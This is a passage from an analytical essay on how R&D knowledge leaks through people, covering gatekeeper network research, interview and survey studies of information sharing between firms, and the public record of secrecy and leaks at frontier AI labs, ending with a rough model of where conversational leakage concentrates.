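The test closest to the R&D meaning of gatekeeper used betweenness centrality, which counts how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors connecting two other people. If information travels along these chains, a person with high betweenness is well placed to pass it on. Co-authors of the most central quarter of stars lost about 3% more than other co-authors, a difference that could easily be chance. But the data are also compatible with an extra loss of as much as 11%, so the test doesn't rule out that central stars mattered considerably more.

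*Stars and Brokers* studied medical scientists with a measure that fits the gatekeeper idea better, namely how far a scientist depends on one co-author for access to more distant scientists in the network. When a star died, co-authors lost more productivity if the star had been their only route to such people. The paper concludes that a scientist's position in the network affects productivity by giving access to knowledge that isn't available from anyone else.

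The two results can both be right. A star may lie on thousands of short chains across the profession while each of their co-authors has several other ways to reach the same people, so nobody would lose much access if the star died. Ruth is less well connected, but if she is the only person at her company who knows any chemists, Daniel has no other route to them, which a count of her contacts wouldn't show.

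Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, looked more closely at how similar a star and a co-author were. They studied 9,263 pairs, each made up of a co-author and one of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. To measure the difference in expertise within a pair, they compared journals by which other journals they cited, then averaged the differences between the journals in which the two people had published. The result is 0 if both people publish only in the same journal, and 1 if their journals cite no journals in common.

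High-quality output fell significantly only for co-authors whose expertise was close to the star's. The number of papers fell for both the closest and the most distant co-authors, but little for those in between.

Si and Wang explain this by supposing that a star supplies both deep knowledge of a shared specialty, which helps nearby co-authors most, and expertise that the co-author lacks, which helps distant co-authors most. At distance *d*, the total loss is *a*(1 − *d*)^α + *bd*^β, where *a* and *b* are the importance of each contribution and both exponents are greater than 1. With exponents of 2, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the loss is 3 for the closest co-authors, 1.2 at a distance of 0.6, and 2 for the most distant. For quality, they assume *b* is close to zero, so the loss shrinks with distance.

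The researchers chose these assumptions, so the model's agreement with the data doesn't prove that the model is correct. But it could have failed to match the data, as an older approach does. That approach multiplies the benefit of novelty by the ability to understand it, and so predicts the largest loss at middle distances, where Si and Wang found the smallest.

These findings suggest that a star's most valuable ideas mainly helped people who already knew the field well. If the same holds for algorithmic insights, how much a leak gives away depends as much on the listener's expertise as on who is talking. An engineer who speaks to 50 customers may give away less of value than one who speaks to a single specialist working on the same problem.

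### Ordinary inventors

These studies all begin with eminent scientists, so they can't show whether knowledge depends on a few people or whether every close colleague is hard to replace. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied American patent inventors in general. They linked patents to tax records from 1996 to 2012 and followed people whose co-inventors died early. In a 2015 draft, Jaravel and colleagues reported 4,714 such deaths.

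Eight years after a co-inventor's death, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more productive together through experience of working with each other. The researchers concluded that disruption to the firm, lost network connections, and the loss of a more accomplished person's knowledge were not the main reasons.

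The 15% isn't directly comparable with the 5% to 8% for the elite scientists' co-authors, because the researchers measured different kinds of output over different periods, and many of the elite scientists' collaborations had ended long before. But the 15% is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few exceptional people hold most of the valuable knowledge. Much of it seems to belong to pairs and small teams, and a company has many of those.

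*Stars and Brokers* seems to disagree about network connections, since it found that losing a unique route to other scientists harmed researchers. The difference may come from the people studied. A medical scientist often gets ideas from other universities, while an inventor in a company may depend more on the few colleagues who share a project. In that case, brokers, the people who provide those unique routes, would matter more in open research communities than inside firms.

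*Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (2026) found that inventors produced more when their co-inventors were more productive, and interprets this to mean that productive partners give people a reason to work harder. Productive people may also choose to work with each other, in which case a map of patents will show prolific inventors clustered together even if none of them brings in much outside information.

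Patents and papers also leave out much of the help that people give each other. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, argued that researchers should judge star scientists by how much they help others as well as by how much they produce. Azoulay and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work, which used the acknowledgments in immunology papers to identify helpful scientists. Someone who regularly solves other people's problems in conversation may never appear as an author. Companies also keep some inventions out of their patents, and these may be the ones they would least like to leak.

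### Who is hard to replace and who could leak

When someone dies, their colleagues lose access to what that person knew, whereas a leak takes no knowledge away from them. The losses after a death therefore show how hard the person was to replace, not how many people knew the same things.

This difference could be large. Suppose five engineers at Ruth's company know which rubber survives the new disinfectant. If one of them died, the others could carry on, and a study of the company's output might show no loss of that knowledge. Yet any of the five could tell a competitor. As a laboratory gets better at spreading useful information among its staff, it depends less on any one of them, but more people could leak that information.

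## Interviews and surveys on what boundary spanners give away

People who bring information into a company have a particular reason to let some out, because outside contacts who help them may expect help in return. Eric von Hippel described this reciprocity between engineers at rival firms in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, based on his research on steelmakers. If an engineer phones a chemist at another firm every month with questions but never answers any, the chemist may stop taking the calls.

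Information that enters one organization has often come from another. Bouty (1998), in *Gérez le paradoxe de vos laboratoires*, cites Allen's finding that more than a third of the messages that brought ideas into projects came from outside personal contacts. Many of these contacts were presumably suppliers or professors, who talk about what they know as part of their job, but some may have worked for firms that would have preferred them to keep quiet.

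But the best-informed people don't necessarily give away the most. Omar keeps up by reading articles, so he owes nobody a favor in return. Ruth hears about so many projects that she may know better than Daniel what a competitor would want, and therefore what to leave out when she talks.

### What steel managers told other firms

In *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, Schrader (1990) surveyed 294 technical managers, such as plant managers and chief engineers, in the American steel industry. Over the previous year, 85% had received a request for technical information from someone at another steel firm, and 83% of all those surveyed had answered at least one.

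Giving information to other firms was therefore normal among these managers, although some did it much more than others. Schrader reports that 19% had received ten or more requests. If they averaged 15 each, and the other managers who received any averaged four, they would have received just over half of all requests. Requests would then be about as concentrated as outside conversations were estimated to be in Lee and Allen's laboratory.

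The survey left out ordinary engineers. It also left out top managers, because preliminary interviews had suggested that they discuss the market with their peers but don't exchange technical information. If so, a gatekeeper who is promoted far enough may reveal fewer technical details, despite knowing more about the company's plans.

To find out how managers decide, Schrader asked half of them about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused. The first group described 119 granted requests. In the second group, two-thirds of the managers who had received any requests could describe a refusal (85 of 128). Many of these managers were therefore choosing what to reveal, rather than answering everybody or nobody.

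| Circumstance | How it was related to giving the information |
|---|---|
| The manager expected the decision to affect future help from the other person | More likely to give (the strongest link) |
| The other person and their firm had a lot of technical knowledge | More likely |
| The other person could easily get the information elsewhere | More likely |
| The two firms competed directly | Less likely |
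| The information was important to the manager's own firm | Less likely |
| The information was important to the other person | No clear link |
| The two were friends with a history of helping each other | No clear link |

Schrader concludes that managers traded information in their firms' interests. In about 29% of the cases where they gave information, the other firm was probably a competitor, but sharing with a competitor didn't always do harm. One manager told people at other firms about a new kind of brick that made furnace linings last longer, because he expected the brick manufacturer to tell them anyway. Schrader also argues that advice on cutting costs was safer to share than advice on improving quality, because steel firms competed on quality and a small saving rarely led a rival to lower its prices.

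The evidence for reciprocity is weaker than the table suggests. Schrader asked managers who had given information whether giving it would improve their chances of getting help later, and asked those who had refused whether refusing would hurt their chances. A manager could easily believe that favors earn gratitude and that a polite refusal does no harm. If managers in both groups believed this, their answers would differ despite their holding the same view of reciprocity.

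Managers were also describing their own past decisions, so someone who had given a rival a useful tip had a reason to remember it as something the rival could have found anywhere. When Schrader tested the questionnaire, managers were much less willing to accept it if it asked directly whether the other firm was a competitor, so he had to infer competition from whether the firms sold similar products to the same customers.

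### What researchers say they hold back

Bouty interviewed 38 R&D researchers at 13 firms in six industries and collected 118 stories about exchanges with outsiders. The researchers said they never knowingly gave away anything they considered confidential, no matter who asked. One refused to discuss any aspect of manufacturing processes, because firms in that field competed on them.

But they had to decide for themselves what was confidential. Employment contracts were too general to settle most cases, and some labeled everything confidential. One researcher saw little harm in discussing which topics the company was working on, since all the large firms were working on the same ones. So we learn little about what researchers reveal when they say they never reveal confidential information, because they may not consider something confidential if they feel comfortable mentioning it.

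They were also reluctant to discuss projects they weren't responsible for. One researcher would not answer even the simplest question about a colleague's subject, for fear of unknowingly revealing a secret. The colleague in charge of that subject did share some information if they got enough in return.

If Ruth behaves the same way, she will talk more freely about her own work than about Daniel's seals, and she will not repeat much of what she hears from colleagues. This weakens the argument that inside contacts make gatekeepers more likely to leak. But these researchers held back because they were unsure what was secret, and a gatekeeper may be unsure less often. Many gatekeepers are also supervisors, who may feel entitled to discuss everything their team does.

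More experienced researchers felt free to share more. A young researcher told Bouty that people at the company never helped outsiders, but an older colleague in the same laboratory had let researchers from another firm come in and run experiments, with no immediate return. Experienced researchers also described younger ones making careless mistakes, and one said that people sometimes sent out a strategically important product without realizing what they were doing. With experience, researchers seem to share more on purpose and less by accident, but the interviews can't show which kind of sharing does more damage.

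### Bargaining with strangers and helping friends

Some of the exchanges Bouty heard about were close to barter, with a researcher offering something in the hope of getting something of similar value back. Because the other person might not return the favor, researchers usually offered fairly ordinary technical information.

Even so, a skilled questioner could learn more than the other person meant to reveal. One researcher went through conference programs in advance and highlighted the people worth talking to. At one conference, the researcher started a technical conversation with foreign competitors about a product they had developed, then asked whether they planned to sell it. They said no, because customers wanted to buy licenses instead. The competitors may not have thought they were giving anything away, but the researcher took their answer to mean that there was no market for the product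 itself, which was useful to know before spending money on a similar one.

Close friends helped each other without keeping track of favors, and they exchanged the most sensitive information. One researcher's company was discussing a project with another firm, not a competitor, where the researcher had a friend. The company suddenly broke off the discussions and gave no reason, evidently by choice. The researcher told the friend why, which meant giving him some inside information.

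In *Interpersonal and interaction influences on informal resource exchanges between R&D researchers*, which is probably based on the same interviews, Bouty (2000) also concludes that researchers exchange strategic resources only when they know and trust each other. If that is right, the number of outside contacts someone has is a poor guide to how much they give away.

This seems to contradict Schrader, who found no clear link between friendship and giving information, but he studied what managers did after someone had asked. Friends may ask more often, as he points out, and they may also know what not to ask for. Bouty's point about friends concerns the most sensitive information, and the information in Schrader's study may have been less sensitive because steelmaking was advancing mainly through small improvements.

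The role of friendship may also depend on where the other person works. *Exchanging information through social links* analyzed 594 links reported by nanotechnology researchers. Trust was essential when university researchers exchanged new information with each other, while reciprocity and friendship were more typical of their exchanges with people in firms and government.

### Benefits to the person who shares

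Engineers may also keep up exchanges because doing so helps with their own work. Teigland and McLure-Wasko (2000), in *Creative Ties and Ties That Bind*, studied an email list at the consulting company Cap Gemini, where specialists in Microsoft products across the Nordic countries asked each other for help. Of 345 members, 83 answered a questionnaire. Those who participated more scored higher on creativity (a correlation of .46) but no higher on general performance. People who relied more on colleagues in their own office scored lower on creativity once the researchers controlled for other factors.

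Everyone on the list worked for Cap Gemini, so this exchange leaked nothing. Later research at the company linked communication across organizational boundaries with creativity and general performance. It covered where people get knowledge, so it can't show how much they gave away in return. But if outside exchanges make people better at their jobs, employees have a personal reason to continue them even when their employer would prefer them to stop.

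### Divided loyalty and careless sharing

Engineers who work closely with another firm may come to feel loyal to the people there. *Dual allegiance and knowledge sharing in inter-firm R&D collaborations* (Husted and Michailova, 2010) proposed a model of how loyalties affect what people share. An engineer might be loyal mainly to the employer, mainly to the collaboration, strongly to both, or not much to either.

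Olander, Husted and Michailova (2013), in *Dual allegiance, knowledge sharing, and knowledge protection*, tested the model through 50 interviews, held in Finland, China and the United States, with R&D staff at two global companies. They found all these patterns of loyalty, and a relationship between people's loyalties and how they shared knowledge. Fifty interviews at two firms can't show how common each pattern is elsewhere. People also may not describe their own loyalties accurately, especially if they feel more loyal to the partner than to their employer.

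People can have strong outside ties and still be loyal to their employer. Chan and Husted (2010) found that software company employees who contributed to open-source projects were loyal to both their company and the open-source community. This fits the finding that gatekeepers in the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied left about as often as other supervisors. But a person who is loyal to both sides can still reveal too much, as the researcher in Bouty's study may have done by explaining the failed project to a friend.

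People can also leak by accident. For *External knowledge sharing and radical innovation* (2018), Ritala, Husted and colleagues surveyed 150 technology-intensive firms in Finland. Firms whose employees shared important knowledge with outside partners in an uncontrolled way had more accidental leaks and were less successful at radical innovation. Ritala and colleagues found no such result for incremental innovation.

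Schrader found that steel firms that took part in informal exchange were doing better, perhaps partly because the industry depended on small improvements. On a seven-point scale, managers at those firms rated their firm's economic success at 5.8 on average, compared with 4.7 at firms that didn't take part. But successful firms may also attract more people who want to exchange information with them. Both surveys compared firms, so neither shows whether a few employees were responsible for most of the sharing.

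### Whether secrecy rules work

Bouty thought banning these exchanges would fail. Researchers who considered an exchange acceptable would carry on more discreetly and stop telling colleagues what they had learned from it. The company would still have the leaks but lose much of the benefit of its employees' outside contacts. Bouty based this prediction on interviews and didn't compare researchers before and after a ban.

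Some rules may weaken employees' sense of duty to protect secrets. *Should I Keep a Secret?* reports on survey interviews with 111 employees at two high-tech companies. Employees who were more familiar with rules restricting access to trade secrets felt less obliged to protect those secrets, while those who were more familiar with rules on how to handle secrets felt more obliged. Both relationships depended on how strictly employees thought the company enforced the rules.

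One possible explanation is that employees see an access restriction as a sign that the company doesn't trust them, and a handling rule as a responsibility. But people who already feel little obligation may also run into access restrictions more often, and so know them better. The study measured how obliged people felt, and people who feel a strong obligation can still reveal too much in casual conversation.

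Confidentiality rules are also hard to enforce when they get in the way of work. Hannah and Robertson (2015), in *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, found that employees at two high-tech organizations often broke or bent such rules, which sometimes forced them to choose between complying and doing their jobs well. This could be a particular problem for gatekeepers, whose usefulness depends on moving information between people.

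Compartmentalization limits each piece of sensitive knowledge to the people who need it. It may prevent leaks even if employees resent it, since people can't reveal what they never learned. But people with access still have to use their judgment, and a company that relies on access restrictions alone may make them less careful. According to strategy+business' *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, employees often find secrecy rules confusing, invasive or heavy-handed, and supervisors need to persuade them that secrecy is central to the company's strategy.

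Bouty similarly advises companies to explain which information matters and why, train researchers in patents and competition, and pair new researchers with experienced ones. Calling everything confidential would only deprive researchers of the information they need to judge well. The advice follows reasonably from the interviews, but Bouty didn't test whether training or mentoring reduced what people gave away.

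### What people take to a new job

People who change employers have to decide what they may share with their new colleagues. *An Examination of the Factors that Influence Whether Newcomers Protect or Share* develops a theory from interviews with 111 employees at two high-tech companies, probably the same people as in *Should I Keep a Secret?*. According to this theory, newcomers first ask whether a piece of knowledge is a former employer's secret or just part of what they know. They also consider whether it is public, whether it is general, and whether it concerns something that didn't work. If they decide it is a secret, whether they share it depends on which employer they feel more obliged to and identify with more.

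This makes it easy for honest people to leak information. If Daniel moved to a rival, he might refuse to hand over a drawing but happily mention which rubbers had failed, because he considers a failed test experience rather than a secret.

The form of the information also seems to matter. Feldman (2006), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Trade Secrets*, surveyed 260 high-tech employees in Silicon Valley. Whether a departing employee had downloaded the information affected how respondents judged the case and whether they intended to share the information themselves. So a company can't assume that employees who are careful with files will be equally careful with what they remember. The sample wasn't random, and what people intend may differ from what they do when a new boss asks.

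### Gatekeepers compared with external stars

None of these studies measured both what people gave away and how many colleagues they talked to, so they can't show whether gatekeepers give away more than external stars or anyone else. Even Zobel and colleagues, who repeatedly surveyed people in a program for exchanging knowledge between firms, measured only how much knowledge the participants brought back to their own firms.

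An external star like Priya, with few contacts inside the company, may know little beyond her own work. But Bouty's interviewees felt freest to discuss their own work, so Priya's isolation may not protect the company much. It could even make her more careless. Bouty found that researchers learn what they can safely say from experience and from older colleagues, and Priya has fewer colleagues to learn from.

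Because of her inside contacts, Ruth could reveal things that Priya couldn't, such as the fact that three teams had given up on the same material. She could therefore do more damage, but she is also more likely to know that this is sensitive, which may make her less likely to reveal it by accident. We don't know which effect is larger.

A researcher could study this by combining a communication survey with Schrader's questions about the last request someone granted or refused. That would show whether people with many inside contacts receive more outside requests, and whether they refuse more of them. But like any self-report survey, it would miss whatever people hid or didn't notice giving away, as may have happened to the foreign competitors at the conference.

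## The public record from AI labs

In July 2026, RAND, an American research organization, published the most detailed public account of how algorithmic insights could leak, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They count both ideas and the code that implements them as insights, but not computing power, raw data, public knowledge, or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They divide the insights into three groups. Some improve a model before or during its main training, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data at scale. Others improve it afterwards, often cheaply, and the rest make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use.

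Weights are easier to guard than insights because they are a large file that a company can keep on a few secured servers. An insight might exist in code on several laptops, a design document, an old chat thread and the memories of thirty people, and securing one of these doesn't protect the others. A stolen insight can also be useful for longer. Someone who steals weights can run that model immediately, while someone who learns a training method can use it in every later model if they have the chips, data and engineers.

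Some of the most valuable insights are too complicated to explain in a conversation. A custom training pipeline, for example, can take tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Before Google published it in 2017, a researcher could have given away the idea in a phone call.

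Some insights spread without anyone leaking them. Once a company releases a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors can see that the approach works and try to reproduce it, so a rival catching up isn't good evidence of a leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks despite having far less computing power, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this partly to DeepSeek's own algorithmic innovations.

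### Ways out through people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight. They took 38 from an earlier RAND report on model weights and added six, most of which involve somebody seeing, hearing or remembering something. The full list includes bribery, extortion, seduction, and training an agent to apply for a job at the lab. It also includes leaks through former employees, who may not realize that something they know is a secret.

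Another of the six is elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone through a seemingly innocent conversation. Conferences, poster sessions and dinners are good places for it, because AI researchers are used to discussing their work and may not know which details their employer wants to protect. One of Bouty's interviewees did something similar by asking foreign competitors at a conference whether they planned to sell a product.

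Elicitation at conferences should work best on people who attend many of them, probably gatekeepers and external stars. An intelligence service choosing whom to bribe would instead look for someone who knows the secret, since it could supply the outside contact itself. Daniel would be as good a target as Ruth if he knew the secret.

The risk also grows with the number of people who work with an insight. A small team can keep some insights to itself, but to use a method, a lab often has to share it with many engineers and support staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that one knowledgeable employee can be enough for a complete theft. They don't estimate how many employees know that much or say whether those employees have many outside contacts.

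They do describe an invented case that shows how secrecy could change who knows what. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. If her company has no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. If it has a need-to-know rule, her manager asks the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary of the part she needs.

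The second company has deliberately created a two-step flow. The team head has to understand Dr. Chen's problem well enough to know what to tell her, much as Ruth had to understand Daniel's. If many requests go through team heads, a few of them will learn what several other teams are working on. Compartmentalization could therefore let fewer people know a secret while giving some of them a gatekeeper's knowledge of the company.

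### The evidence behind the RAND report

Twenty experts gave their views for the report, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and reviewed published work. The experts considered threats that work through people the most serious, and thought even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could feasibly exploit a former employee.

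The experts judged what could happen and didn't count leaks. Most of them specialized in security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so they may have known more about how spies work than about how researchers talk to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full ratings, but that appendix covers compartmentalization instead. They also give no real example of elicitation at an AI lab. Their report is a good guide to the routes a company should think about, but it doesn't show which ones people use most.

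### How much a leak could be worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing power (2^(12/8)) to get the same result. They also report that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year, which would make growth in computing power a larger source of progress than better algorithms.

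Anthropic has since put more emphasis on algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in model capabilities had come from better algorithms, not just more computing power. He said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had generally assumed. He also said that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures. If that is right, its methods would be valuable to those competitors.

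We can't tell from this whether the progress came from a few large ideas or hundreds of small ones. If it came from a few, somebody could give away much of a company's lead in an evening. With hundreds, a competitor would learn only a little from any one conversation, and would gain much more by hiring someone who had worked with many of them.

### Talk at San Francisco parties

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known claim that AI secrets spread socially. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between teams. He said a spy could learn these secrets at any San Francisco party or by looking through office windows.

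He also thought the problem was solvable, because probably only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the key details of any one breakthrough, and the lab could vet and monitor them closely. But those people may differ from one breakthrough to the next. If a lab has 20 important secrets and 30 people need to know each one, it could have to monitor anywhere from 30 to 600 people.

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, so he could have seen how freely information moved there. His claims about parties are harder to assess, because he doesn't say which secrets he heard, who told him, or whether they were accurate. He mentions rumors and articles about various labs' supposed methods, but some rumors are wrong. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thought China was downloading all American AI research every night. Andreessen called this his own assumption, so it adds no evidence.

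Another of Aschenbrenner's examples suggests that secrets can survive many opportunities to leak. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms seem to keep their secrets. An insight that can be explained in a conversation is easy to leak, but people may still choose not to reveal it, as the researchers Bouty interviewed said they did.

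Later accounts add little first-hand evidence. Some of the experts at the RAND workshop said that a compact insight could leak through casual conversation at a party. They were describing a possibility, and some had probably read the essay, since they met in San Francisco about a year after it appeared. In August 2026, Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* quoted Joshua Achiam describing the city's AI social scene as very young and full of irreverence and insecurity. His description doesn't show whether people reveal secrets at parties.

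Nobody seems to have said publicly that they learned a particular method at a party and then used it at another lab. Anyone who did would have good reasons to keep quiet. The claim that methods spread this way is plausible and fits what Schrader and Bouty found in other industries, but the number of people repeating it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

### Court cases and dismissals

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential information three years later, while a new Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google's data centers use to train large AI models. Some were chip blueprints, which fall outside RAND's definition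 of an algorithmic insight, but the software may have included some insights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

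Ding had at least one important outside contact, the company that wanted to hire him. But nothing in these reports suggests that his colleagues relied on him for advice or outside information, so there is no reason to call him a gatekeeper. He needed access to documents, which many employees with few contacts would also have had.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made similar accusations about people who left for OpenAI. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving. The next month it sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to get its trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. The accusations mostly concern access to files, and they don't establish whether any of these people were well connected inside xAI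 or outside it.

Aschenbrenner's own case looks more like ordinary contact between researchers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety and security on the way to advanced AI, for their comments. He said he had first checked it for sensitive information, but OpenAI considered some of it confidential.

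By Aschenbrenner's account, the document contained plans and ideas about safety rather than a method for improving models, so it probably wasn't an algorithmic insight. But from Bouty's interviews, we would expect disagreements like this about what is confidential. Aschenbrenner had outside contacts whose opinions he valued. We don't know whether he also ranked high for contact with colleagues, so we can't say whether he was a gatekeeper.

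### Why the known cases mostly involve files

Court cases are a biased sample of leaks. Copying a file can leave a record on a company's computers that investigators can show to a court, while a conversation usually leaves only two people's memories.

We can't tell from publicly known leaks whether insights leave AI labs mostly through copied files or through conversation. Suppose employees at several labs leak 100 insights, 10 by copying files and 90 by talking, and the labs discover half of the copying but only one of the conversations. The public then hears about six leaks, five of which involved files, and might conclude that copying is the main problem. The public would hear about the same six leaks if employees had leaked the same 10 insights by copying files but only one by talking.

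The same bias affects what we can learn about gatekeepers. If Ruth reveals confidential information, she probably does it over lunch. A hundred people like her could leak for years without appearing in a court record, while one engineer who uploads documents may end up on trial. The shortage of obvious gatekeepers among the known cases is therefore very weak evidence that gatekeepers don't leak, and no evidence that they do.

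Careful thieves are also less likely than careless ones to appear in the record. The judge in Ding's case described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A competent spy might copy the same documents unnoticed.

A company that suspects someone has revealed a secret in conversation may have trouble proving it. The competitor can say that its own researchers had the same idea, and this will often be true, since several labs are working on the same problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give a company an advantage for only weeks. Such a secret might be worthless by the time a court could decide how the competitor learned it.

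The RAND report shows how easily a case about files can be used to illustrate other kinds of leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about former employees largely because of what they remember. But their one example is the 2025 indictment in Ding's case, which concerns documents he took while he still worked at Google.

### People who move between labs

People who change labs take what they remember with them, and usually nobody has a reason to investigate. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At a steady rate of departure, the labs would lose about 11%, 18% and 20% of their employees a year. Lee and Allen cited an estimate of 12.1% a year for engineers when they were writing, so AI labs may lose people somewhat faster than ordinary engineering employers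 did then.

At 18% annual attrition, a lab with 1,000 employees would lose 180 a year. Many would know nothing a competitor wanted, or would go to a university or an unrelated business. But even if only one in ten took useful knowledge to a competitor, that would be 18 people a year, far more than the number of leaks from any lab that have reached a court.

SignalFire also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. OpenAI's larger staff could explain part of that gap. Still, if people carry insights with them, the labs that attract the most staff from competitors should gain the most insights, whether or not they are trying to learn anyone's secrets.

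Not all of the people who leave are researchers. In one week in August 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI had lost its chief revenue officer, its head of ethics and a former chief operating officer. It also reported that someone who quit OpenAI's robotics team had joined Anthropic, and that someone had left a Meta lab to start a company. These are ordinary job changes, and nothing suggests that any of these people revealed a secret. But executives can know what a lab plans to do next without being able to explain how its models work, while an engineer who joins a competitor may understand the models but not the plans.

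None of these figures identifies gatekeepers. If AI labs are like Katz and Tushman's laboratory, most departing employees won't be gatekeepers, but a gatekeeper who does leave may know about more projects than other departing employees.

### What labs say about secrecy

At least one lab was limiting access to its insights before Aschenbrenner wrote his essay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in August 2023 that the company shared each of its "compute multipliers" only with the people who needed to know about it. Compute multipliers are methods that have the same effect as more computing power. Amodei said that, as a result, very few people could leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one.

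Amodei's account of Anthropic's rules doesn't fit well with Aschenbrenner's statement that labs had basically no separation between teams. Aschenbrenner may have been generalizing from OpenAI, or Anthropic's rules may have been looser in practice than Amodei described. Both were describing secrecy at their own employers, but Amodei had a reason to make it sound strong, and Aschenbrenner was arguing for much stricter security.

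Labs have also become more reluctant to publish. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that leading labs had stopped publishing their algorithmic advances. They still release some information about results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well the company's models had predicted text over time. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a similar graph for its models the next month, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Competitors can see from such graphs how fast a lab is improving, but not how it is doing so. McCandlish admitted that disclosing Anthropic's use of computing power would also weaken the company's competitive position, but thought the information had become too important to withhold.

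Some of the most senior people at each company made these disclosures deliberately. The disclosures show that a lab's leaders can reveal valuable information with permission, and counting their outside contacts would not distinguish this from a leak.

Outside evaluators learn more than the public does. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR's staff had already seen that evidence but don't work for Anthropic, so a survey of Anthropic's employees would miss any conversations the evaluators had about it with other people.

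Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said in 2026 that stopping governments from stealing model weights would require "extreme" measures that seemed incompatible with developing AI quickly, as Transformer reported. A company can at least keep weights in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be worse for insights, because protecting them means restricting ordinary conversations and documents.

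### No map of who talks to whom

No study seems to have mapped communication inside a frontier AI lab, one that develops the most capable models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues didn't attempt it. A lab that had made such a map for its own use would have good reason to keep it private, because it would show a spy whom to approach.

The public figures cover only access to secrets. Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people could see them and that dozens needed any one of them, while Amodei said that very few people knew all of Anthropic's compute multipliers. Neither said how often these people talk to anyone outside their company, so we don't know whether those very few are in regular contact with researchers from other labs.

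## Where leaks would concentrate and which protections follow

Nobody outside an AI lab can count its leaks, but we can work out what the gatekeeper research would imply under stated assumptions. For leaks through conversation, a person's contribution depends on how often they talk to outsiders, how much sensitive knowledge they hold, and how readily they disclose it in a conversation. Multiplying the three gives each person a score, and dividing that score by the total for all staff gives their share of the leakage.

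Data exist only for the first of these, from the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied. Gatekeepers there had an estimated 96 of the 759 weekly conversations with outsiders, or 13%. If they knew and disclosed as much as everyone else, they would also account for 13% of the leakage. Suppose they know three times as much that is worth leaking, because colleagues tell them about so many projects. Their 96 conversations then count as 288, and their share rises to 30% (288 of 951). If they also disclose half as readily, because they have a better idea of what is sensitive, their share is 18% (144 of 807).

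The "three times" and the "half" are assumptions, and no study has measured either. The table adds the earlier rough estimates for the other external stars.

| Assumption about gatekeepers | Gatekeepers (20 people) | Other external stars (49) | Everyone else (276) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know and disclose as much as others | 13% | 40% | 48% |
| They know three times as much | 30% | 32% | 38% |
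| They know three times as much and disclose half as readily | 18% | 37% | 45% |

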